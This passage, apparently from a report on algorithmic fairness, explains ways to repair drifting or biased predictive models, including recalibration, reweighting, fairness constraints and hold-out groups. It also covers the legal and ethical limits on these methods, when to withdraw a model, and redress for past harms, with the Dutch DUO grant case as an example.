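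Rates can also become equal while outcomes get worse for everyone. In data from an online lender, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The new cut-offs made the rates almost equal by raising predicted defaults from under 4 percent to about 40 percent in every quarter, although only 20 percent of borrowers defaulted. Part of that rise came from the tool's different definition of accuracy, and Narla did not separate this part from the effect of the fairness rule.

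Reducing one fairness gap can widen another. When Asiaee and Aryan recalibrated scores in synthetic data and then chose cut-offs to equalise selection rates, the gap in those rates fell from 10.6 points to 2.0, but the gap in error rates grew from 2.9 points to about 15. Without recalibration, the gap in selection rates fell almost as far, to 2.3 points.

#### Legal limits in the United States

U.S. law may prohibit employers from using this remedy. The U.S. Code makes it unlawful, when selecting people for jobs or promotion, to adjust the scores of employment-related tests or "use different cutoff scores" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. As worded, this also rules out recalibrating test scores by group.

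In lending, the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) forbids creditors to consider the same five characteristics in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless the law permits or requires it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended these rules in April 2026, and the summary in CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* mentions no relaxation of that ban. The amendment removed the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could count as discrimination because of its unequal results. Lenders therefore have less legal reason to correct a gap, and they still have no general permission to do so with separate cut-offs.

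### Correcting a model without retraining it

An earlier method, *AdapFair* (Huang, Tang and Chang, 2024), repairs a model that nobody can retrain. A small neural network alters each person's data before the fixed model scores them. The developer trains this network to keep the predictions accurate while bringing the groups' scores closer together. When the data drift, only the small network needs retraining. The method compares the groups across all their scores, so the repair doesn't depend on one cut-off.

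The method needs the model's gradients, which show how a small change in each input would affect the model's error, so a hospital that receives only scores from a vendor can't use it. It would also be hard to explain to a rejected applicant why the model had scored an altered version of their data.

Later methods avoid some of these problems. Asiaee and Aryan's method needs only scores and group membership. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) presents a method that trains the model from the start to stay fair across a chosen range of group proportions, without later retraining. This protects against changes in the mix of groups, but not necessarily against changes within a group. In that paper's experiments, a rival method called Shifty returned no model in up to five of ten runs at a given setting, which is inconvenient but at least lets the developer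 know not to promise too much.

### Changing how the model is retrained

Reweighting counteracts training that favours the larger group. If group B supplies 10 percent of the records, counting each of its records nine times gives the two groups equal influence. But counting 500 records nine times adds no new information. Amsterdam's reweighting worked on one set of applications and failed on the next, so the developer must test the weights again on new cases.

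A group with few recent records may gain more from retraining on all the data gathered so far. Tanner and colleagues explain that older records smooth out the changes between versions but slow the model's response to new trends. If a model is retrained after a sudden change on 13 quarters of data with equal numbers of records, only 8 percent of the records come from the newest quarter. Giving each quarter half the weight of the one after it would raise the newest quarter's share of the total weight to about half.

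In one test using UK cystic fibrosis records, a survival model was updated over ten years. Updating the model worked better overall than leaving it unchanged, but the published results did not include gaps between groups. The results of a diabetes study did include them, and neither cumulative nor recent data was better for every group.

A developer can also add a fairness constraint to the training, accepting a slightly higher average error in return for a smaller gap between groups or a better result for the worst-served group. Lett and colleagues trained models to reduce the highest rate of missed admissions in any group while keeping overall accuracy high. Across groups defined by ethnicity and gender, the average share of missed admissions fell from 14.2 to 12.5 percent in the adult department, and from 10.8 to 10.2 percent in a children's hospital.

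The effect depends heavily on the method. *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness-Aware Machine Learning Models* reports an index of calibration error, where zero is perfect. For Black patients, the index fell from 0.52 to 0.47 with a fairness constraint and to 0.30 with training that concentrates on the worst-served group. The constraint had mixed effects on smaller groups, and both methods slightly increased errors for White and Asian patients.

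An updated model still needs to be tested on each group separately, because many updating methods guarantee improvement only on average over several years (*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*).

### Fresh labels from randomly chosen cases

None of these methods can supply outcomes that nobody recorded. A lender that approves a random sample of normally refused applicants to monitor its model can also use that sample to help repair it. If the lender approves 5 percent of these applicants, each approved applicant gets a weight of 20 in the next training set. A computer should choose the sample, because staff who picked promising applicants would recreate the original problem. If the model drifted because it trained on its own labels, people can label a random sample of new cases instead.

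The remedy is slow, and the heavy weights let a few unusual people sway the model. Random sampling can also hurt the people in the sample. When the lender in the earlier example approved 50 applicants at random, 30 did not repay, and some of them may be worse off than if the lender had refused them. In a welfare office, random checks mean investigating people whom nobody suspects.

### Hold-out groups

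If acting on the model changes the outcomes, the developer needs to know what would have happened without it. To find out, staff care for a random sample of people, called a *hold-out group*, as they would if the model didn't exist. The developer then trains the next version only on that group's records.

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which prevents some cases and so distorts the records. Women in the hold-out group would get no score, and their doctors would decide about aspirin in the usual way. Women who had a score but no treatment are not an adequate substitute for this group, since their doctors may have had reasons not to treat them.

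The group's size is a compromise between harm to the people held out and harm to everyone else from a poorly trained model. Suppose there are 40,000 patients, each person held out bears one unit of harm, and a model trained on *n* held-out people causes everyone else 25/*n* units each. Holding out 1,000 people gives the lowest total harm, 1,975 units. Holding out 250 gives 4,225 units because the model is poor, and holding out 4,000 gives the same total because so many people go without the model.

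Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, with a well-chosen hold-out group, the total cost grows no faster than the population to the power of two-thirds. If the population is eight times as large, the cost is at most about four times as high, whereas it would be eight times as high under a method that leaves a lasting error in everyone's score. The proof assumes that risks keep changing and that more accurate scores directly reduce harm.

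#### The ethical dispute

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues admit that using a hold-out group "appears ethically tenuous". They argue that it confines the harm to a few people, while the alternatives spread errors across the whole population.

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) sets out the objections to hold-out sets. A doctor who could have a useful score has a duty to consider it. Clinical trials avoid this conflict because nobody yet knows which treatment is better, but with a hold-out set, everyone expects the score to help. Asking for consent would respect patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other people, so the retrained model might serve some groups worse. Not asking could damage trust. Choosing whole hospitals at random would give patients in the same hospital equal care, but care would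 then depend on where people live.

They compare SPARRA with the Epic Sepsis Model. SPARRA estimates a Scottish patient's risk of emergency admission within a year, and family doctors weigh it along with many other factors. A hold-out group could be acceptable there because any harm is likely to be small and slow. The Epic Sepsis Model checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for a condition that can kill quickly, so withholding its alerts would be a gross violation of research ethics. But its errors would also do more damage than SPARRA's. The scores that are most dangerous to withhold are usually also the most dangerous to let become inaccurate.

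SPARRA faces this problem. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Scottish doctors could already see the old score when its developers trained a new version, so the recorded risks may have been too low. However, the case for hold-out groups comes largely from one circle of researchers, as Aslett and Liley co-wrote both papers that make it.

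A hospital that records every intervention could try to model the interventions' effects instead. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) sets the effect of a treatment, such as a blood pressure drug, to its known causal value. This makes predictions less accurate, so the paper proposes using an ordinary model for a patient's first score and a causal one for later changes in treatment. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) cautions that causal methods based on routine records can wrongly attribute the effects of other differences between patients to treatment.

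Another option is to give the new model the old model's prediction as an input, so that it can learn how people responded to that prediction. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) finds that this helps but isn't enough, because the results depend heavily on the rule that turns predictions into decisions. A rule that maximises accuracy can lead to too much or too little treatment.

The surgical company logs every call, so it can model the calls' effect more easily than most companies could. If it still needs a hold-out group, fairness makes the group's size harder to choose. Suppose the 40 hospitals discharge 10,000 patients from group B each quarter and one in ten returns. Holding out 5 percent would give the company only about 50 returning patients from that group. Holding out a larger share of group B would improve the model for that group sooner, but would place more of the burden on patients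 the model already serves worse.

### When to withdraw a model

Repair is the wrong choice if any of the following is true:

- No available version meets the minimum for every group, and the resulting harm is serious.
- The recorded outcome doesn't measure what matters, as when a model uses the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need. A new cut-off can't fix that.
- The only repair that works is unlawful.
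- Nobody can find out within a reasonable time whether a repair has worked.
- Staff do the job about as well without the model. Amsterdam's pilot found problems in barely a larger share of investigations than caseworkers had, which left little reason to keep trying.

The developer and the field operators should agree on these criteria, and on a deadline for repairs, before anything goes wrong. Once something has, both will have put money and effort into the model and will be tempted to try one more fix.

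Before withdrawing a model, they should also compare it with whatever would replace it. The surgical model exceeds its limit on the gap between groups, but it still catches more than the required 75 percent of returning patients in each group. If the hospitals had no other way to choose whom to call, patients in both groups would lose useful calls when the model was withdrawn. Switching off a welfare model that wrongly flags people for investigation is different, because it stops the harm those flags cause.

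### Repairing past decisions

Fixing the model does not help people it has already harmed. The surgical company can ask nurses to call patients the model missed who left hospital less than 30 days ago, but for most others a call would come too late. A lender can rescore the applicants it refused and invite those who should have passed to apply again.

A Dutch case shows how expensive this can become, although it involved a biased way of selecting people for checks, not a retrained model. DUO, the student finance body, looked for students who claimed the grant for living away from home while staying with their parents. Its staff first considered how close a student lived to their parents, according to NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024). Students with a migration background usually live closer, so DUO checked them more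 often without using their background as a criterion.

Dutch News' *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded* (2024) reports that the Dutch government set aside €61 million to repay about 10,000 students. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Repayment of unjust DUO fines could take years*, €47 million of this was for the students and €14 million was for the work of repaying them. The government later added compensation of up to €2,000 per student, with a budget of €80 million, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students discriminated against by DUO to receive compensation of up to*.

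Half of that second budget will be spent on administration, and the process may last until 2030, according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*. Some of the money will go to students who did cheat, because the government treats evidence from discriminatory checks as unlawful. About a thousand others may have lost part of their grant in a period with poor records, and they will have to come forward themselves. An organisation can find such people itself if it logs each decision, the model version behind it and the action that followed.
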